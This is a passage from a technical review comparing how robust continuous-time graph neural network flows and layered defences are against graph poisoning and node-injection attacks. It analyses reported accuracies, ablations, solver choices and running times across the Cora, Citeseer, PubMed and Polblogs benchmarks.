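| Citeseer | GraphCON | 57.3 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| PubMed | GRAND | 83.7 | 86.5 | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| PubMed | GraphBel | 85.1 | 86.1 | 81.0 | 85.2 |
| PubMed | GraphCON | 80.8 | 86.2 | 68.1 | 85.8 |

The fractional version is 1 to 12 points more accurate than the ordinary one in all nine cases, but the gain depends on the size of the attack. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, all three fractional flows are slightly less accurate than the ordinary ones. The large gains appear only at 20% and 25%.

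Two baselines make flows look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues had reported 86.0% for GraphCON on PubMed a year earlier, and against that figure the fractional version gains only 0.1 points instead of 5.4. In the Cora results, the GAT column repeats GCN's figures from 10% upwards, so GAT appears to fall to 47.5%. Eliasof and colleagues list 54.8%, which puts GAT level with ordinary GRAND and above GraphCON. GAT is also at least as accurate as the three ordinary flows on Citeseer. Among flows without a fractional derivative or a projection, only GraphBel clearly beats GAT on either of these two graphs, and it does so only on Cora.

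### Why the projection helps on Cora and hurts on PubMed

The projection raises GRAND's accuracy by 21 points on Cora but lowers it by more than 15 on PubMed, to well below GCN's 75.5%. Chu and colleagues describe their models as insensitive to the share of changed edges, citing GraphCON on Citeseer. When that share rises from 0% to 25%, GraphCON loses 13.2 points of accuracy without the projection and 1.7 with it. On PubMed, however, the projection increases GraphCON's loss from 3.9 points to 15.5.

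Ordinary GRAND loses 27 points on Cora between the clean graph and the strongest attack, so a defence has a lot to recover. On PubMed it loses only 1.4 points, so a defence can hardly help. This explains why the defence brings no gain on PubMed, but not why it brings such a large loss there.

The projection seems to have made the PubMed models depend more on edges. Unprojected GRAND barely changes under attack, whereas projected GRAND declines steadily from 81.6% to 68.2%, much as GAT does. Projected GraphCON stays within 0.4 points of projected GRAND at every attack level, although the unprojected flows differ by up to 2.9 points. The base flow therefore seems to matter little, and the cause of the decline is probably something the two projected models share, such as the projection, the final layer that separates the classes or the training procedure.

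Excessive shrinkage is one possible explanation, because the projection makes all features decay towards zero. With a decay rate of 1 and a stopping time of 10, the bound guarantees, up to a constant factor, that features shrink to less than 1% of their original size for ordinary flows and to about 41% for $\beta = ½$. The final layer must then work with very small differences. This explanation fits the milder results of the fractional versions on PubMed, but ordinary projected flows on Cora undergo the same decay and do well.

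Two-stage training is another possible explanation. The projection changes the dynamics after most of the flow's weights have adapted to the dynamics without it, and settings that suit Cora may not suit PubMed. Removing the projection and the separating layer one at a time on the poisoned PubMed graphs would help identify the cause, but Chu and colleagues removed the separating layer only in their injection tests.

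The problem also affects the fractional models to some extent. Chu and colleagues list fractional GRAND without the projection at 80.0% on PubMed, which makes the projected version look 4 points better, but Kang and colleagues had reported 86.5%. With the 2024 figures as baselines, the projection lowers accuracy on PubMed for all three fractional flows and all three ordinary ones.

### CSGNN under Metattack

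Eliasof and colleagues designed CSGNN, which evolves the adjacency matrix along with the features, to resist poisoning. The table compares it with other models on the same graphs, again with 25% of edges changed. Mid-GCN is a GCN whose filter emphasises patterns of intermediate smoothness, and GCN-SVD is another name for SVD-GCN, the low-rank defence.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
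|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSGNN | 74.5 | 72.9 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| Fractional GRAND with projection | 76.7 | 67.2 | – | 84.2 |
| HANG-quad | – | – | 86.9 | 85.0 |
| Mid-GCN | 72.9 | 69.1 | – | – |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 86.8 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 60.8 | 59.9 | – | 83.7 |
| GCN-SVD | 52.1 | 57.2 | 48.7 | 82.7 |
| GCN | 47.5 | 56.9 | 49.2 | 75.5 |

CSGNN is the most consistent flow in these tests. It ranks first on Citeseer and is within about two points of the best model on the other three graphs. On Polblogs, it leads HANG-quad by only half a point, but its results vary by 0.7 points between runs, compared with 8.9 for HANG-quad.

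On Cora, several defences are more accurate than CSGNN. Both projected versions of GRAND beat it with 25% of edges changed. GARNET, a layered defence that rebuilds the graph from its main patterns of connection, reaches 82.2% with 10% of edges changed and 81.3% with 20%, compared with CSGNN's 80.4% and 77.5%. On PubMed, CSGNN is ahead of GARNET by about a percentage point.

CSGNN may also benefit from how Eliasof and colleagues chose its settings. They searched over learning rates, step sizes, numbers of layers and several other settings, using accuracy on the validation nodes. Many of the competitors' figures are identical to those that Zhao and colleagues copied from the Pro-GNN paper, so those models probably did not get an equally broad new search.

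### Nettack and random edges

In the Nettack tests, Eliasof and colleagues targeted test nodes with more than 10 edges and allowed up to five changes per node. With five changes on Cora, CSGNN classified 83.3% of the targets correctly, compared with 66.2% for Pro-GNN. GNNGuard had reached 77.5% on Cora in the tests from its original paper, but on Citeseer it reached 86.5%, compared with 84.6% for CSGNN.

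In a second version, Nettack could also change features, and each attack started from the graph left by the previous one. CSGNN outperformed GCN, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN on Cora and Citeseer, but the comparison included no other models.

Adding random false edges is a much weaker test. CSGNN still had 78.4% accuracy on Cora when there were as many false edges as real ones, whereas Metattack lowered it to 74.5% by changing a quarter as many edges. CSGNN matched or beat the other models at most levels of random noise.

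Newer layered defences are hard to compare with these results. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each node's features into several subspaces, filters neighbours separately in each, and trains the model so that classes form compact, well-separated clusters. Its main results are for the Min-Max attack, which none of the flow papers used. The paper also tests Nettack on the same version of Cora, with feature changes switched off. GJDNet's performance stayed stable, while that of GCN, RobustGCN and GCN-Jaccard fell sharply after two changes per node. CSGNN also outperformed these three models in most of its own Nettack tests, but no experiment has run GJDNet and a flow on the same attacked graphs.

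### What CSGNN's parts contribute

Eliasof and colleagues removed the adjacency flow from CSGNN and repeated the strongest attacks. Under Metattack, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.3% on Cora and from 72.9% to 70.2% on Citeseer. Under Nettack and random edges, it fell by 1 to 2.4 points. Evolving the graph helps, but on Cora the version without it is still 23 points ahead of GCN, so most of CSGNN's advantage comes from its feature layers, its training or its settings.

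The adjacency flow also roughly triples the training time, from 3.3 to 9.2 milliseconds per epoch, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of nodes.

It is less clear that contraction helps. A version with contractive feature layers reached 72.3% accuracy on Cora under the strongest Metattack, two points below the unrestricted version, and the two were almost equal on Citeseer. Eliasof and colleagues also measured how much 350 trained networks with different settings increased the distance between nearby inputs on Cora under Nettack. About 9% of the networks increased it by more than a factor of 1.2, and none of these exceeded 40% accuracy. Eliasof and colleagues conclude that good settings tend to produce contraction or mild expansion. However, a badly chosen learning rate could make a network both expansive and inaccurate, so the correlation does not show that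 expansion causes the errors.

CSGNN does badly when it cannot train on the damaged graph. Eliasof and colleagues trained it on clean graphs from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and then injected nodes. The SPEIT attack lowered its accuracy from 73.8% to 49.7% on Cora and from 73.2% to 32.5% on Citeseer, and TDGIA lowered it by about as much. Eliasof and colleagues suggest that CSGNN may need a different training procedure for such attacks. Its architecture may also contribute, because its feature layers don't divide by node degree, so many injected edges can add up to a large effect on one node.

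### Unit-test graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published altered graphs that each target one particular defence, such as GNNGuard or Pro-GNN, whereas Metattack and Nettack are not tailored to the defence. Eliasof and colleagues call the published graphs unit tests, after the small automatic checks that programmers run on code.

CSGNN was run on the unit tests for Citeseer and Cora-ML (a different version of Cora), with budgets of a few per cent of the edges. It did better relative to GCN than the other models compared, which included GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and a network that ignores edges. Beating the network that ignores edges means that CSGNN still got some benefit from the attacked graph.

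No flow has passed a more demanding poisoning test than this one, but the attacks were designed against other defences and then transferred to CSGNN. CSGNN has neither GNNGuard's similarity filter nor SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation, so its accuracy on these graphs shows how well the weaknesses of other defences carry over to it. Although a large drop in accuracy would have exposed a weakness in CSGNN, a small drop doesn't show how much damage an attack designed against CSGNN could do.

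Eliasof and colleagues write that researchers should ideally develop a defence together with an adaptive attack, but that designing one is difficult, and they did not build one for CSGNN. Because CSGNN's adjacency flow ignores node features, an attacker could start by looking for false edges that the trained flow preserves. The attacker could then choose among them by differentiating through CSGNN's own training, as Metattack does for a GCN.

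## Which design choices account for the measured robustness

The flows that resist attacks best differ from GCN and GAT in several ways at once, including their attention weights, how fast they mix features, and their tuning. In experiments that change one of these at a time, continuous time accounts for little of the robustness.

### Three discrete updates or an accurate flow

The most direct way to test whether continuous time contributes to robustness is to keep the equation and change the solver. Zhao and colleagues did this for GRAND on Citeseer with four solvers. Euler steps of length 1 reduce GRAND to three rounds of ordinary averaging, while the adaptive Dormand–Prince solver closely approximates the exact flow. The table shows accuracy averaged over their three transferred injection attacks, PGD, TDGIA and MetaGIA.

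| Model | Euler, step 1 | RK4 | Symplectic Euler | Dormand–Prince |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 39.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| GraphCON | 41.9 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| GraphBel | 45.1 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 41.2 |
| HANG | 72.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 |

Solving the equation more accurately did not make any of the four models more robust on average. Accuracy rose under some attacks and fell under others. For example, the Dormand–Prince solver lowered GraphBel's accuracy by 16 points under PGD but raised it by 6 under TDGIA. A few entries for GRAND and GraphCON are identical down to the standard deviation, which suggests copying errors, but GraphBel and HANG also did not benefit on average.

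Song and colleagues had run a similar test on their own version of GraphBel, also on Citeseer.

| Solver | Reported step size | Clean | SPEIT | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Adams | 1 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Implicit Adams | 2 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| Implicit Adams | 10 | 70.2 | 64.1 | 65.8 |
| Explicit Adams | 1 | 69.7 | 62.9 | 64.8 |
| Explicit Adams | 2 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Explicit Adams | 10 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
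| Dormand–Prince | adaptive | 70.9 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

Six of the seven results under SPEIT are between 64% and 67%, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. If the reported step size is really the number of steps, as the running times suggest, a flow with a single implicit step is as robust as one with ten.

### How well HANG conserves energy

HANG conserves energy only if the solution is exact. A frictionless oscillator shows how large the error of its three Euler steps can be. Its energy is $H = (q^2 + p^2)/2$, so $\dot q = p$ and $\dot p = -q$. After one Euler step of length $h$,

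$$(q + hp)^2 + (p - hq)^2 = (1 + h^2)(q^2 + p^2)$$

With $h = 1$ the energy doubles at every step. The table starts from $q = p = 1$ because HANG also starts with equal position and momentum.

| Time | Exact position | Exact energy | Euler position | Euler energy | Symplectic position | Symplectic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
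| 2 | 0.49 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 1 | 0 | 8 | −1 | 1 |

By time 3, Euler's method has multiplied the energy by eight and the distance between any two solutions by 2.8, although the exact motion leaves both unchanged. For every starting value with $q = p$, the computed position is zero at time 3, whereas the exact position is zero at time 2.36.

Shorter steps reduce the error. At time 3 the energy is 35% too high with steps of 0.1 and 3% too high with steps of 0.01. RK4 loses less than 4% even with steps of 1.

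Symplectic Euler instead updates the momentum first and uses the new momentum to update the position. The oscillator's energy then fluctuates but does not drift, and the method preserves volume exactly, as the true flow does. Zhao and colleagues call this method inherently energy-conserving. However, the simple explicit version prevents drift and preserves volume only if the energy is the sum of a term in $q$ and a term in $p$. HANG's energy network mixes $q$ and $p$, so its energy can still drift with this solver.

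The energy that the trained HANG gains or loses depends on its weights, so it cannot be inferred from the oscillator, and Zhao and colleagues do not report it. HANG kept between 70% and 74% accuracy under every attack with all four solvers. Either its energy was nearly constant even with Euler's method, or its robustness does not depend on accurate conservation. Recording the energy at each step of the trained model would help decide between these explanations.

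Running a finer solver would be a better test if the weights stayed the same, because a network trained separately with each solver can adapt to that solver's errors. If HANG's accuracy fell sharply when weights trained with Euler steps were run on a fine solver, its robustness would come from the three-step network, not the equation. The test should include white-box attacks, because the published comparison of solvers used only transferred attacks.

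To test whether energy conservation itself makes HANG robust, one could keep its energy network but add friction, or replace Hamilton's equations with gradient descent on the same energy. If these versions were equally robust, the energy network's architecture would explain the robustness.

### A limit on attention

GraphBel limits the norm of its attention matrices by dividing each one by its largest singular value (spectral normalisation). Song and colleagues removed this limit and varied the number of stacked flows on Cora.

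| Stacked flows | Clean, with limit | Clean, without | SPEIT, with limit | SPEIT, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 69.9 | 63.6 | 59.0 |
| 3 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 56.8 |

With four flows, the limit adds 5 points under attack and less than 1 on clean data. GraphBel leads GAT by 24 points in the same setting, so the limit accounts for about a fifth of that lead. GAT also uses attention and could have a similar limit, but Song and colleagues did not try this.

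Depth mainly helps on clean data. Going from one flow to four raises clean accuracy by 12 points and accuracy under attack by less than 3.

### The exponent and speed of diffusion

Heat flow and mean curvature flow belong to a family with an exponent $p$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial t} = \tfrac12 \operatorname{div}\big(\lVert \nabla z \rVert^{p-2}\, \nabla z\big)$$

Heat flow has $p = 2$ and mean curvature flow has $p = 1$. Two nodes with no other neighbours approach each other at a speed proportional to $g^{p-1}$, where $g$ is the gap between them, so with $p = 3$ they approach a hundred times faster when the gap is ten times larger.

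Song and colleagues compared exponents $p$ of 1, 3 and 4 on Citeseer and concluded that robustness falls as $p$ rises. They left $p = 2$ out of this comparison, but their results for GRAND on the same graph cover that case.

| $p$ | Clean | SPEIT | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean curvature flow) | 70.5 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| 2 (GRAND) | 69.5 | 39.9 | 54.9 |
| 3 | 69.2 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| 4 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 63.4 |

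The trend disappears once GRAND is included. The results also count against the usual explanation for GraphBel's robustness, that its diffusion slows down where features differ sharply. Flows with $p = 3$ and $p = 4$ speed up there, yet they are almost as robust as mean curvature flow.

The robust flows may instead have slow diffusion in common. GraphBel's second set of normalised weights makes a node with $d$ equally weighted neighbours change $d$ times more slowly. Mean curvature flow also has such weights, and the versions with $p = 3$ and $p = 4$ probably do. If injected edges raise a node's degree to 12 and its neighbours' features stay fixed, then by time 1 the node keeps 37% of its own value in GRAND and 92% in a flow with the second set of weights. After three stacked flows, ignoring the linear maps between them, these figures fall to 5% and 78%.

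A layered network could have the same protection. The update

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \frac{1}{d_i}\big(\bar x_i - x_i\big)$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average of the neighbours, also keeps 92% of the node's value per layer when $d_i = 12$.

Learning the speed of heat flow gave a large gain, which supports this explanation because changing the speed is equivalent to changing the stopping time. The advantage of heat flow over layered networks also depends on the size of the attack. With 10 injected nodes on Citeseer, heat flow reached 69.1% and APPNP 68.7%, but with 50 nodes heat flow led by 32 points.

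GraphBel may also make little use of edges. In another test on Cora, Song and colleagues flipped edges at random and perturbed node features with PGD. When they changed 80% of the edges and altered 80% of the nodes' features by at most 0.01, accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 72.3%. With a limit of 0.1 on feature changes, it fell to 40.3%. They concluded that the model resists changes to edges better than changes to features. But a model that barely uses edges would behave the same way. Testing a network without edges on the same refined graph would show how much GraphBel gains from them.

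### Fractional order, projection and the separating layer

Chu and colleagues tested GRAND, GraphBel and GraphCON with and without a fractional derivative, and with and without the Lyapunov projection. The table averages their reported accuracies over these three base flows, the three citation graphs and the three transferred injection attacks.

| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
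| Ordinary derivative | 46.4 | 69.4 |
| Fractional derivative | 59.6 | 71.9 |

The fractional derivative adds 13 points on its own but only 2.5 when the flow already has the projection. The two changes may therefore correct much the same weakness. (The disputed PubMed figures for fractional GraphBel change the average by less than a point.)

The order of the derivative also changes how much a flow diffuses, so isolating the effect of memory would require a comparison with an ordinary flow stopped early enough to diffuse by the same amount.

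The final layer that separates the classes contributes little. When Chu and colleagues replaced it with a standard fully connected layer, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 1.1 points across the same three graphs. The drop averaged 1.9 points for fractional flows and 0.3 for ordinary flows. The standard layer did better in 13 of 54 comparisons, most clearly for projected GraphCON on Cora under TDGIA, where accuracy was 69.6% with the standard layer and 60.5% with the separating layer.

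Projected GRAND without the separating layer still had 78.9% accuracy on Cora under PGD, compared with 36.8% for GRAND. Most of the gain must therefore come from the projection, the second stage of training, the mere presence of an extra layer, or different settings. Training GRAND in two stages with the extra layer but no projection would narrow down the possible causes.

In CSGNN, evolving the adjacency matrix likewise accounts for only a small part of the lead over GCN on Cora under Metattack.

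### Layered networks with similar constraints

A layered network can have stability guarantees much like those of a flow. GCORN is a GCN whose weight matrices are close to orthonormal, so $W^{\top}W \approx I$. If they are exactly orthonormal, multiplying by them never lengthens a node's feature vector. Multiplying by the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$ never increases the norm of the feature matrix, and setting negative values to zero never increases distances. Every layer is then contractive, and changing $\hat A$ to $\hat A'$ alters the output of $K$ layers by at most $K\,\lVert \hat A - \hat A' \rVert\,\lVert X \rVert$, the same bound as for plain repeated averaging.

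*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the accuracy of GCORN and HANG on graphs in which Metattack has changed 25% of the edges. SG-GSR is a layered defence that refines the attacked graph.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5 | 56.9 | 49.2 | 75.5 |
| GCORN | 69.5 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 70.8 |
| HANG | 68.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 85.1 |
| SG-GSR | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
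| SG-GSR with RGDM | 79.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 |

GCORN and HANG are within about a point of each other on three graphs. On PubMed, HANG leads by 14 points and GCORN does worse than an ordinary GCN. The ranking also depends on the size of the attack. With 15% of edges changed, GCORN is 10 points ahead of HANG on Polblogs and 5 behind on Citeseer.

The comparison is not fully matched. HANG's averages on Polblogs and PubMed equal those that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, so they probably come from that paper rather than from new runs with equal tuning. In the Nettack tests, the averages listed for HANG on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs are those of HANG-quad. With five changes per target, GCORN is less than 2 points behind HANG-quad on both Cora (66.9% against 68.8%) and Citeseer (71.7% against 73.5%), while GCN reaches 55.5% on Cora and 47.6% on Citeseer.

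SG-GSR beats every flow tested at this attack level on Cora, Polblogs and PubMed, and trails CSGNN by 0.2 points on Citeseer. Robustness to these poisoned graphs therefore does not require continuous time.

The "diffusion" in RGDM, the robust graph diffusion model, is a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, not a flow. An autoencoder first compresses each node's features and neighbourhood into a vector, while a learned mask drops suspicious edges and a penalty favours vectors with a few strong shared patterns. The diffusion model then generates new vectors for each class, and a decoder turns them into labelled nodes with edges to the original graph. A classifier trains on the attacked graph and the new nodes.

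Wang and colleagues' experiments are more useful here than their model, because they isolate causes better than the experiments on flows do. They compared each classifier with and without the generated nodes on the same attacked graphs. For SG-GSR on Cora, the nodes added 1.3 points of accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3, while SG-GSR's accuracy varied by 1.3 points between runs. They also started from an older generator, which lowered that accuracy from 77.8% to 75.6%, and added the new parts one at a time. The edge mask raised accuracy by 1.0 point, the penalty then added 0.8 and a sparser decoder 1.7.

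Zhao and colleagues come closest to this with two experiments that give a flow (HANG) and a layered network (GCN) the same additional defence. In the first, on Cora under Nettack, GARNET cleans the graph before training. Averaged over attacks that make one to five changes per target, GARNET raises GCN's accuracy by 9.9 points and reduces HANG's lead over GCN from 4.6 points to 2.2.

The second experiment adds adversarial training on PubMed. Under white-box PGD, this raises GAT from 38.0% to 80.9%, well above the 68.6% of HANG without adversarial training. HANG with adversarial training reaches 88.9%. Under white-box MetaGIA, however, the adversarially trained GAT reaches only 44.4%, compared with 84.6% for HANG without adversarial training. Adversarial training can thus matter more than architecture against the attack used in training, but its protection may not extend to other attacks.

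### The missing comparison

None of the flow papers compares a flow with a layered network that matches it in everything except time. To do this, one could solve GRAND up to time 3 in 3, 30 and 300 Euler steps. All three versions would have the same encoder, attention weights, decoder and total amount of diffusion, and the three-step version would be a layered network with shared weights. All versions should be tuned equally, tested on the same attacked graphs in the transfer tests, and each given a separate white-box attack.

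A second group of models would add to GAT, one at a time, the features that distinguish the robust flows: the limit on attention, shared weights, and updates that keep most of a node's own value when it has many neighbours. If a GAT with all three matched GraphBel's robustness, continuous time would not be needed to explain it. Chu and colleagues mention layered networks with Lipschitz constraints as related defences but do not test any.

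### Running time

Three Euler steps take little time, so a flow is not necessarily slower than a layered network. Zhao and colleagues measured the time per prediction on Cora, using three steps for flows and three layers for layered networks.

| Model | Time (ms) | Model size (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 2.3 | 0.73 |
| GraphCON | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| GCN | 3.9 | 0.38 |
| GAT | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| GraphBel | 6.2 | 0.73 |
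| HANG-quad | 14.4 | 0.94 |
| HANG | 17.2 | 0.90 |
| GNNGuard with GCN | 95.9 | 0.38 |

HANG takes about four times as long as GCN, but GNNGuard takes 24 times as long.

Accurate solvers add a lot of computing time for a small gain in robustness. In Song and colleagues' tests on Citeseer, GraphBel's diffusion ran about four times slower with Dormand–Prince than with the solver used in their main experiments, but accuracy under the SPEIT attack improved by only half a point. With Dormand–Prince, GRAND took 20 milliseconds and plain heat flow took 13, about as long as one GNNGuard step in the same test.

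Chu and colleagues report that the projection adds little to training and prediction time, although their models also need a second stage of training. RGDM needs much more computing time before the classifier's training begins. On PubMed, training its autoencoder alone took 153 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.
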